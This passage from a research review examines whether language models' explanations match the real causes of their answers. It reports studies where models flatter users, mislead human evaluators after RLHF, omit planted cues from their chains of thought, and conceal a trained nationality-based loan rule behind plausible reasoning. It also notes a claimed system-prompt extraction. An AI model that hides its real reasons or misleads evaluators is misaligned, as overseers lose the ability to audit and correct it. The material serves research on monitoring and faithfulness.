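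It is less clear how much of this preference ends up in the trained model. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three sycophancy benchmarks on successive checkpoints of three open models. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. The preference stage raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

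One of these tests counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under increasingly forceful objections. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score on it rose from 60.5% to 63.8% during DPO. Blank and colleagues measured a much larger rise for an Olmo 3 model of the same size, so the apparent effect of preference training depends heavily on the test. The base models scored between 59% and 78% on Yang and colleagues' version, which suggests that it partly measures unstable answers and not only a habit of pleasing people. Human raters may also have contributed to a habit that appears before preference training. If the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning came from assistants that had already been through preference training, the model could learn by imitation a habit that raters had helped to create.

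A model can also be sycophantic while explaining its answer faithfully. Suppose a user objects to a correct answer and the model switches only because of the objection. If it writes "you disagreed, so I have changed my answer", the switch is sycophantic but the explanation is faithful. If it writes "I rechecked the figures and you are right", the explanation is unfaithful too. A benchmark that only counts switches gives both responses the same score.

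### Predicting a model from its explanations

A reader who knows why a model gave one answer should be able to predict some of its other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

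Chen and colleagues call the share of correct predictions an explanation's *precision*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

$C^*$ is the set of changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader infers, and $o(x')$ is the answer the model gives. The bold 1 equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

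On yes/no questions about general knowledge, precision ranged from 76.8% to 83.9%, depending on whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the explanation and whether it did so before or after answering. Explaining first made no clear difference. On a second task, picking which of two responses people had preferred, precision was between 85.2% and 93.0%, but GPT-4 stood in for the human readers. As a check, Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had *not* chosen. Predictions from those explanations were right only 38.2% of the time, which is below chance, compared with 83.4% for the normal ones. Ordinary explanations therefore carry information about a model's other answers.

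The most important result for preference training from Chen and colleagues is that the plausibility of explanations had almost no correlation with their precision. People rated how factually correct and coherent the explanations were, and among four explanations for the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012. The ratings were noisy, with individual raters' plausibility scores correlating with each other at 0.388, but the usual correction for that noise only raises the figure to about 0.02. Precision was noisy too, because each score rested on a small number of changed questions, and this would also push the correlation towards zero. Chen and colleagues could therefore have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

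If the finding holds, rewarding explanations that raters find plausible doesn't necessarily reward ones that help people predict the model. Chen and colleagues suggest training directly on predictability. They did not compare any model before and after preference training, so the study doesn't show that preference training makes explanations less informative.

Precision is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Suppose the bank's model rejects applicants because they live in poor districts but gives their debts as the reason. If people in those districts usually have heavy debts, a loan officer who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. Only an unusual case, such as a debt-free applicant from a poor district, would show that the explanation is wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which changed questions a test includes.

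Another gap in their design is that readers may guess many answers from common sense, and the overall precision of about 80% includes those easy cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) addresses this by testing in two phases whether people, and language models acting as judges, predict a model's answers better once they have seen its explanations. The gain between the phases measures what an explanation contributes better than precision alone does. The paper also compares several ways of changing the questions.

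People may also give an explanation more credit than it deserves because it looks like an explanation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024), a position paper with no new experiment, cites older psychological research in which irrelevant extra information made a request more persuasive. It also describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, which answered that it was real. Sarkar argues that a model's explanation is another output with no special authority over the first, and he recommends that chat products say so. His claim that models *cannot* explain themselves is stronger than this evidence supports. Chen and colleagues' comparison with forced explanations shows that self-explanations can be informative, even if readers are poor at telling which ones are.

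### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after training against a reward, with people checking the answers. In one task, the models answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for their choice. In the other, they wrote short programs. For the stories, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against either a reward model specific to the task or a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was a weak automatic check rather than a learned preference: whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how the evaluators checked code and was chosen for that reason.

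Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements, and they didn't know which model had produced what. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but the evaluators approved of more outputs and made more mistakes:

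| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluator error, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their wrong answers were. The error column combines wrong outputs that evaluators accepted and right ones that they rejected. When correctness stays the same, each additional wrong output accepted raises approval and error equally, while each additional right output rejected raises error and lowers approval. For programs, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the evaluators' new errors were wrong outputs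 they accepted. For stories with the task-specific reward model, error rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0. This implies that about a third of the new errors were right answers that evaluators rejected, so greater persuasiveness doesn't fully explain the change.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so less effort doesn't explain the result either. Their comments indicate that the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing, while its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model on true correctness, it became more accurate, and its errors misled people far less often.

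The most serious criticism concerns the training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the story. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, and the model being trained received only the first 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not reward it for being correct, so persuasion was the main way to score well.

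Chandna and colleagues then reran the story task with the general reward model. They switched to a newer model that could fit the full text, gave the story to both the model and the judge, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%, which is chance. When they kept the newer model but again hid the story from the judge and truncated it for the model being trained, accuracy stayed close to chance.

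The replication is partial because the replicators did not repeat the study with human evaluators, rerun the programming task or test the other reward model. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was an intended feature, because real raters also lack the time to check long documents. That is a fair description of some rating work, but the paper did not mention the missing story, and its claim was about standard training practice. The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from a model trained under a judge that couldn't check them. They are weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the judge has the relevant text. This fits Lang and colleagues' theory, in which the distortion comes from the evaluator's ignorance.

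Neither study was designed to measure whether the arguments were faithful. A wrong answer with a persuasive argument might come from a model that misread the story and reported its misreading accurately. But when Chandna and colleagues checked the original setup, they found that their trained models stuck to one letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and then argued for it from the story. Since the choice hardly ever changed, the story can have had little to do with it, and most of those arguments can't have given the real reason. An evaluator who sees one answer at a time can't notice this pattern. Before RLHF, the model already answered B in 88.5% of cases, so RLHF was not the main source of the pattern.

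### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Another case involved ordinary users instead of paid evaluators. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

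According to OpenAI's own account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. Users' approval did not reveal the sycophancy, which the company recognized within days. This is evidence about flattery, and OpenAI's account does not cover whether the model's explanations matched the causes of its answers.

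OpenAI was less certain about why the model changed. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. In an earlier post, which the blogger Simon Willison quoted at the time, OpenAI said more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither statement provides a controlled comparison.

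Fortune (2025) reported a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. He said the prompt differed between the update and the restored version in ways that could account for the flattery. Even if the text he extracted was genuine, OpenAI had rewritten the system prompt on 27 April to tone the model down, so the differences he found may have been part of the remedy rather than the cause. Retraining the update without the thumbs signal, and then with that signal as the only change, would separate these possibilities, but OpenAI reported no such runs.

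## Behavioural tests of whether stated reasons match real causes

Researchers can also test explanations by changing the question or the written reasoning, running the model again, and comparing what it does with what it writes. This doesn't require people to judge the explanations or researchers to look inside the network. In one common design, the researcher adds a cue to the question that favours a particular answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The mathematics problems with a forbidden solution book, described earlier, are a variant of this design. In another, the researcher keeps the question the same, alters the written reasoning, and checks whether the answer changes too. The same model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

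### Planted cues

The first design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Miles Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. In a typical version, the researcher asks each multiple-choice question twice, first without a cue and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model answers A the first time and C the second, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue. If 200 questions produce 40 such switches, and 10 of the 40 explanations mention the cue, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

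Some of those switches may have nothing to do with the cue, because models often vary their answers from one run to the next. Switches to the uncued options can be used to estimate how many. Suppose each question has four options, and in 16 cases the model switched to one of the two that were neither its first answer nor the cued one. That is about 8 chance switches per option, so about 8 of the 40 switches to the cued option were also due to chance. If none of those 8 explanations mentioned the cue, the corrected share of explanations that mention it is 10 out of 32, or 31%.

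Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this design to the chains of thought of two reasoning models. Some cues looked harmless, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or fake metadata that contained the answer. Others suggested misconduct, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the correct answer.

| Share of chains of thought that mentioned the cue they used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
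|---|---|---|
| All types of cue | 25% | 39% |
| Cues involving unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

If the blind-judge argument is right, models will mostly leave out what raters dislike. R1 fits this prediction, since it mentioned the suspicious cues about half as often as cues in general, but Claude mentioned them more often than cues in general. The comparison is confounded because the message about unauthorised access also included an instruction to decide whether to use the information, which may have prompted a discussion that a line of metadata would not.

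Chains of thought that left out the cue were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models also seemed to mention the cue less often on harder questions.

Anthropic expected more training on difficult problems to help, on the theory that a model which relies on its reasoning will write down more of what matters. Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and coding problems did at first make an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often mention what influenced its answers, with relative increases of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The gains then levelled off, and even after much more training the rate of such mentions did not exceed 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, or 20% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

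In a further experiment, training rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the cues pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of the prompts, but in over half of the test environments its chain of thought mentioned the cues less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a cue points to fish as the answer to a question about what increases the risk of cancer, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the cue.

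A rate of 25% describes only answers that a cue changed, which in the worked example were 40 out of 200, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of all the model's explanations are false. Anthropic also notes that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought.

The test can also be too harsh. A professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider answer C and find a good argument for it. An explanation that gives the argument without mentioning the professor is incomplete, but the argument did contribute to the answer. The test scores this explanation the same as one the model made up after settling on C. In other cases the test is too lenient, because it only detects causes that the researcher planted. Even then, it misses a cue's influence when the cue and another factor would each have produced the answer alone.

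### Preferences that arrive by different routes

A professor's tip is an artificial cue. In ordinary use, a model more often picks up on what the user wants to hear, and preference training can reward it for going along. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether reasoning models disclose that they are tailoring an answer to the user.

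The 100 scenarios cover five kinds of preference, such as liberal or conservative politics, and each scenario has cues for both sides. One concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue is either an explicit summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model has to infer that preference. The cue is worded the same way whether it appears in the user's message or in a tool's output, where it would appear if an AI agent had looked up the user's files.

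Gema and colleagues use a stricter criterion than a mention. A chain of thought could note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side without ever recording a decision to tailor the answer. They count only chains that state such a decision. The share of cases in which a model silently follows the cue is then

$$\text{silent following} = \text{rate of following the cue} \times (1 - \text{rate of stating the decision})$$

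If half of a model's answers match the cued preference, and 40% of those matching answers include a stated decision to follow the cue, then the model follows the cue without stating it in 30% of all answers.

All 15 open-weight models, from eight families and with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, stated the decision more often when the cue was explicit. They also stated it more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it was in tool output, by margins ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1. Difficulty in reading the cues doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Gema and colleagues showed 11 of the models the cues alone, every model identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time, although explicit cues were clearer.

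Instructions helped only a little. Asking models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the two locations in seven models, but in Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because silent following of cues in the user's message increased. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

The rates depend partly on the judge model. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, counted more stated decisions than the first for every model tested, but ranked the models similarly.

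Coincidence is a bigger concern. Each scenario has cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time. Because the overall rates of following were between 43% and 58%, we can't tell from them how many answers the cue caused. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm position without a cue. But if cues in tool output have less influence, more of the matches there will be coincidences, in which the cue had no effect for the model to disclose. This could account for part of the gap.

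Models disclose a cue most readily when it appears in the user's message, which is where earlier tests usually put it. The disclosure rates from those tests may therefore overstate how often agents that get most of their information from tools would disclose cues.

### A criterion taught by reward

Researchers who train a model to use a particular criterion don't have to infer the cause of its decisions from switched answers. Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this with loan decisions in *Do models say what they learn?*, using an income rule in the experiment described earlier and nationality in their main one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model to write its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. They rewarded it for following the format and for making the "correct" recommendation, which was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

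The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, mostly in a summary of the applicant's details, compared with 42.8% before training.

Two applications described a 65-year-old administrator with a bachelor's degree whose yearly expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, and differed only in the applicant's nationality. In its reasoning about the Canadian, the model called the deficit a minor concern and recommended approval. For the American, it treated the same deficit as a sign of financial strain and recommended rejection.

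The sensitivity of a criterion can't fully explain why models leave it out of their stated reasons. Arditi and colleagues also trained models to decide by age, education or occupation, which a loan officer might reasonably consider, and these models didn't often name the deciding factor either. Models trained to decide by positive net income were the exception. One likely reason for the omissions is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, so it can't reinforce mentions of nationality in a model that never makes them. Earlier training may also have contributed, because the starting model had already been fine-tuned as a chat assistant, which could make it less likely to cite a protected characteristic. The study did not include a base model for comparison.

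Arditi and colleagues then applied the second design to the same model. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the original reasoning word for word, and had the model produce only a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, even though the rule now required the opposite. Most recommendations therefore followed the written reasoning rather than the applicant's nationality.

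This model is thoroughly unfaithful by the first test, although the second shows that its reasoning largely determines its answers. Both results are correct, because nationality slanted the reasoning, which then led to the recommendation. An auditor who ran only the second test would give the model a good score and miss the discrimination.

A commenter on the post objected that the model may decide before it writes anything, then read the decision off its own rationalisation because that is easier than finding one word in the prompt. In a follow-up, the model could continue the old reasoning before making a recommendation, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. So in some cases the extra writing led the model back to its rule. This result is compatible with the commenter's account that the reasoning has influence only because nothing trained the model to ignore it.

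Arditi and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it used only one model. Their automated judge evaluated each response separately, so it couldn't detect when the model applied different standards to different applicants. When the rule was to approve only applicants with a negative net income, the model's responses described deficits as negligible and surpluses as too small. The judge counted this as honest use of income, so the study probably overestimates how faithful the reasoning was.

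### Changing the written reasoning

The standard reference for the second design is *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by Tamera Lanham and colleagues. If a model uses its chain of thought, cutting it short or inserting a mistake should sometimes change the answer. If the answer never changes, the model probably reached it some other way. Yu and colleagues' truncation test and He and colleagues' filler test, both described earlier, follow the same logic.

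Cutting a model's reasoning short can also reveal cues that it used without mentioning them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, stopped chains of thought at successive points and measured how strongly the model already favoured a single answer. They counted a correct answer as a shortcut if the model got the problem wrong without the cue. On mathematics problems, the model tended to settle on shortcut answers early, while its confidence in other answers built up gradually.

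In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned during training that the question number was secretly the answer. The early-settling test detected these shortcuts with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms). GPT-4o, given only the reasoning, scored 0.62. The advantage was smaller, 0.73 to 0.64, when the prompt openly attributed the answer to a professor. A model may also settle early because it can recall the answer, so early settling is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut.

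Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, go further and replace the start of the model's reasoning with a false argument. Their procedure has four steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 writes a plausible but flawed argument for a specific wrong answer to each question. GPT-5 screens the arguments, and people check a sample. This left 7,186 questions in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and paper reviewing.
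2. The model under test answers each question normally. Its output has a chain of thought $r$, a final answer $a$ and sometimes an explanation in between.
3. The researchers place the flawed argument $r'$ at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. This produces new reasoning and a new answer.
4. o3 reads each part and records which answer it supports. On a sample of these labels, it agreed closely with human annotators.

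A model is faithful on a question only if it passes three tests:

$$\text{RF} = \mathbf{1}\big[\chi(o)=1 \;\wedge\; \chi(o')=1 \;\wedge\; \kappa(o,o')=1\big]$$

Here $o$ is the normal output and $o'$ is the output with the inserted argument. $\chi$ is 1 if every part of an output supports the same answer, or if the model openly explains a change of direction by pointing to a flaw. $\kappa$ is 1 if the insertion changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer. Questions count only if the inserted argument contradicts the model's original reasoning, since otherwise there would be no change to detect.

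Suppose the bank's model normally rejects an applicant, with consistent reasoning, and the inserted argument favours approval. The definitions then lead to these verdicts:

| What the model does next | Consistent? | Influenced? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and approves | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Concludes "approve", then rejects | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Argues for rejection and rejects, ignoring the inserted argument | No | No | Unfaithful |
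| Points out the flaw in the argument, then rejects | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. A model that openly corrects a mistake and returns to its original answer reasons well and reports its reasoning honestly, but it fails because the insertion changed neither conclusion. The measure therefore partly rewards a model for being easy to mislead.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful by this definition. The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion, which includes silently correcting the false argument. A lack of influence was less common, so the weakness in the last row probably doesn't account for most of the total. Faithfulness scores ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. They were lowest on code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues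 suggest that a model has to change course after a mathematical error to finish the problem, but can defend either side of a legal question.

They also compared training stages within two model families. The figures in brackets are the share of questions on which the inserted argument contradicted the model's own reasoning:

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% (69%) | 65.9% (42%) |
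| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.1% (74%) | 61.4% (70%) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% (54%) | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% (72%) | 50.9% (73%) |

Faithfulness fell by 14 points in MiMo and 10 points in Olmo when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. Han and colleagues attribute this to rewards that depend only on the format and the final answer. But the MiMo model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning scored about the same as the base model, so the reward alone doesn't seem enough to cause the drop. Some of Olmo's drop could also come from preference training, because Olmo 3's developers apply direct preference optimization (DPO) between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't report that stage separately.

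Editing tests can't detect a cause that the stated reasoning omits, such as nationality in the loan model's case. They also wrongly fail the explanations described in the theoretical section, which are accurate but don't influence the decision. Finally, the model probably wouldn't have written the edited text itself, so it may respond to that text differently than to its own reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduce faithfulness?

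In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. They rewarded correct answers to questions about counting, spatial relations and, in some runs, geometry. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the conclusion of the model's reasoning tended to match its final answer less often.

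These tasks may not need much reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed the chain of thought in five released models that other groups had trained in a similar way, accuracy usually changed by less than two points and sometimes improved. Such models can give the right answer even if the reasoning before it stops supporting it. When Zhao and colleagues credited correct answers only if the reasoning agreed with them, the agreement held up better. They warn that results varied strikingly between training runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than between different training datasets. They also state that they measure whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer, not whether it is faithful to the internal computation.

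*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, March 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of their written reasoning at a time and measuring *necessity*, the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% both on mathematics problems and on judging whether a review was positive. Two DeepSeek-R1 models scored above 90% on mathematics and between 36% and 40% on reviews. GPT-5.4 scored 9% on mathematics and 0.1% on reviews. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes models rely on their written steps.

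The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The study compares finished products from different companies, which differ in far more than one stage of training. Both R1 models are distilled, and distilled models normally learn by imitating a larger model's outputs rather than through reinforcement learning. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the reasoning version of Grok-4, so Basu and Chakraborty classified it as not trained by reinforcement learning because of how it behaved in their test, which makes the argument partly circular. Nemotron-Ultra, which they put in the same group, reached 89% necessity on mathematics.

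The o4-mini scores also look suspicious. In the sufficiency test, the model saw the review and one sentence of its earlier reasoning, and had to answer "positive" or "negative". Guessing would reproduce the earlier answer about half the time, but o4-mini did so in only 1.6% of cases. Most likely, the software could not extract an answer from many replies and counted these as changed answers. When Basu and Chakraborty fixed a similar extraction problem on another task, Claude Opus's necessity score dropped from 73% to 3.5%.

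Even if the scores are right, the studies don't measure the same thing:

| Study | What it measures | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Consistent response to an inserted false argument | Training stages of the same model | Lower after fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Agreement between the reasoning and the answer | Points during training | Generally falls |
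| Yu and colleagues | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | One model before and after training | Falls on 19 of 40 tasks |
| Anthropic | Mentions of a planted cue | Points during training | Rises, then levels off at a low rate |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Effect of deleting one sentence | Different companies' models | Higher in models classed as trained by reinforcement learning |

The 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 based on Qwen is among the models tested in both Han and colleagues' study and Basu and Chakraborty's. On mathematics, deleting a sentence changed its answer 91% of the time, but it was faithful by Han and colleagues' definition on only 33% of questions. The two sets of mathematics problems overlap in their sources, so the difference comes mostly from the tests. A model may need every line of its own calculation, because it has to fill the gap left by a deletion, and still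 correct a false argument inserted by someone else without saying so.

The studies that follow one model through training are better evidence of what training does. They suggest that rewards for correct answers often weaken the agreement between reasoning and answers, and that these rewards can strengthen or weaken the model's reliance on its reasoning, depending on the task. Yu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both found that changing the reward changed the result, and none of the studies shows that the effect is inevitable.

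### Is an unfaithful chain of thought still useful?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues argue from this kind of evidence that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that people shouldn't treat it as an account of how a model reached its answer. This broad conclusion seems right as a warning to a bank that wants to give applicants the true reason for a refusal. The loan model's reasoning was fluent, relevant and influential, but it would have misled every applicant.

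Monitoring has a lower standard to meet, because an auditor doesn't need a complete explanation to catch a problem. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be very informative. A model can follow a professor's tip without any intermediate steps, so the tip may not show up in the text. But if the hint gives the answer in a code that takes ten steps to break, the model will probably have to write the steps down, and a reader will see them even if the model doesn't acknowledge using the hint. This applies the theoretical section's argument about hard tasks to cue tests. Anthropic accepts part of METR's argument, and suggests that a model may be unable to hide its real reasoning on harder tasks.

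Reasoning can also be informative when a reader compares several examples. Neither of the two loan explanations mentions nationality, and each is plausible alone, but comparing them shows that the same $1,090 deficit counts for little in one case and heavily in the other. An auditor could also compare approval rates by nationality without reading any reasoning, as Arditi and colleagues point out, but would have to suspect nationality first. Cue tests have the same limitation, which is one reason other researchers look for biases, such as those in hiring, directly in the model's activations.

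METR's argument is less reassuring about simple influences, such as a user's preferences. Gema and colleagues gave transcripts to two monitor models and asked them to detect answers that had adopted the user's preference. Access to the chain of thought detectably helped the newer monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, when the preference had appeared in the user's message, but not when it had come from a tool. The older GPT-4o-mini benefited in both cases, so how much a chain of thought reveals also depends on what the monitor can work out without it.

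## Studies of the inside of reward models and preference-trained models

Researchers who have the weights can also look for reasons inside the two networks involved in preference training, the reward model and the language model. The reward model outputs a single score for each response, with no explanation of why one response scores higher than another.

### Changing one attribute of a response

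Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain a reward model's preference between two responses by rewriting one of them and scoring it again. In their example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The preferred response recommends revising bonding types and practising with a friend, while the rejected one vaguely suggests reading a book. Making the preferred response vaguer lowers its reward, but not below that of the rejected response. Its reward does fall below that of the rejected response when it is rewritten to tell the student to copy from the friend. Jiang and colleagues call a rewrite that flips the preference a *counterfactual* and one that leaves it unchanged a *semifactual*.

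The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each response 15 times, each time changing one attribute, such as harmlessness, correctness or verbosity. GPT-4o picked out the words relevant to the attribute, then changed the text around them to make the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. The reward model's sensitivity to an attribute is measured as the share of comparisons in which changing that attribute flips the preference. The method requires only the reward model's scores, not access to the network's internals.

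Jiang and colleagues used the method to show that two reward models can agree for different reasons. They tested two small models with the same architecture, only one of which had trained on comparisons about harmlessness. Both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number to one that tried to identify the number's owner. The model without the harmlessness data reversed its preference when a rewrite made the refusal less assertive, less relevant or less appropriate in manner. The other model reversed its preference only when a rewrite made the refusal less sensitive or less informative.

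Some of the preferences were undesirable. On a question about betting on dog fights, the model trained with harmlessness data correctly preferred an evasive response, but it gave that response a higher reward when a rewrite added disrespectful language or false information. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models also preferred some disrespectful rewrites. A language model trained on such scores may learn to exploit them, and the next section covers audits of a model trained to do so.

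Each attribute name describes the instruction given to GPT-4o, which isn't necessarily what changed the score. For example, advice to copy from a friend is more harmful than advice to practise, but it's also worse advice for passing an exam, so the reward model may have reacted to either change. The search also fails fairly often. It found counterfactuals for both responses in 80% of comparisons about helpfulness but in only 33% of those from HelpSteer2, a dataset with much longer responses.

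### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Explaining a score by what happens inside the network requires some way to describe the activations. Most of the studies below use sparse autoencoders. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activations at one token in one layer. A common version computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

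The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ then maps the result to $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of the original activations $\mathbf{x}$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the matrices to make $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close to $\mathbf{x}$ as possible.

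Marks and colleagues use a version with a penalty instead of a fixed number of active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which adds up the activity of all the features. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, as in most of their runs, a feature active at strength 2 adds 0.002 to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that. A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active features and a poorer reconstruction.

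Neither version refers to human concepts. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature might stand for, usually by giving a language model the passages where the feature is active and asking for a description. Like other explanations, this description can be plausible without being faithful. Marks and colleagues also warn that an autoencoder can learn features that the network doesn't use, or blends of several features. The next section covers benchmarks on which the technique does poorly.

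### A reward as a sum of features

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model called SARM whose score is a weighted sum of autoencoder features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, z_i$$

They first trained an autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, using only the activations at the end of each sentence to try to capture the meaning of whole sentences rather than single words. They then removed the layers of a Llama 3 language model above the middle one and attached the autoencoder's encoder there. Keeping the encoder fixed, they trained the layers they had kept and the weights $w_i$ on a public preference dataset. The largest SARM's autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can contribute to each reward.

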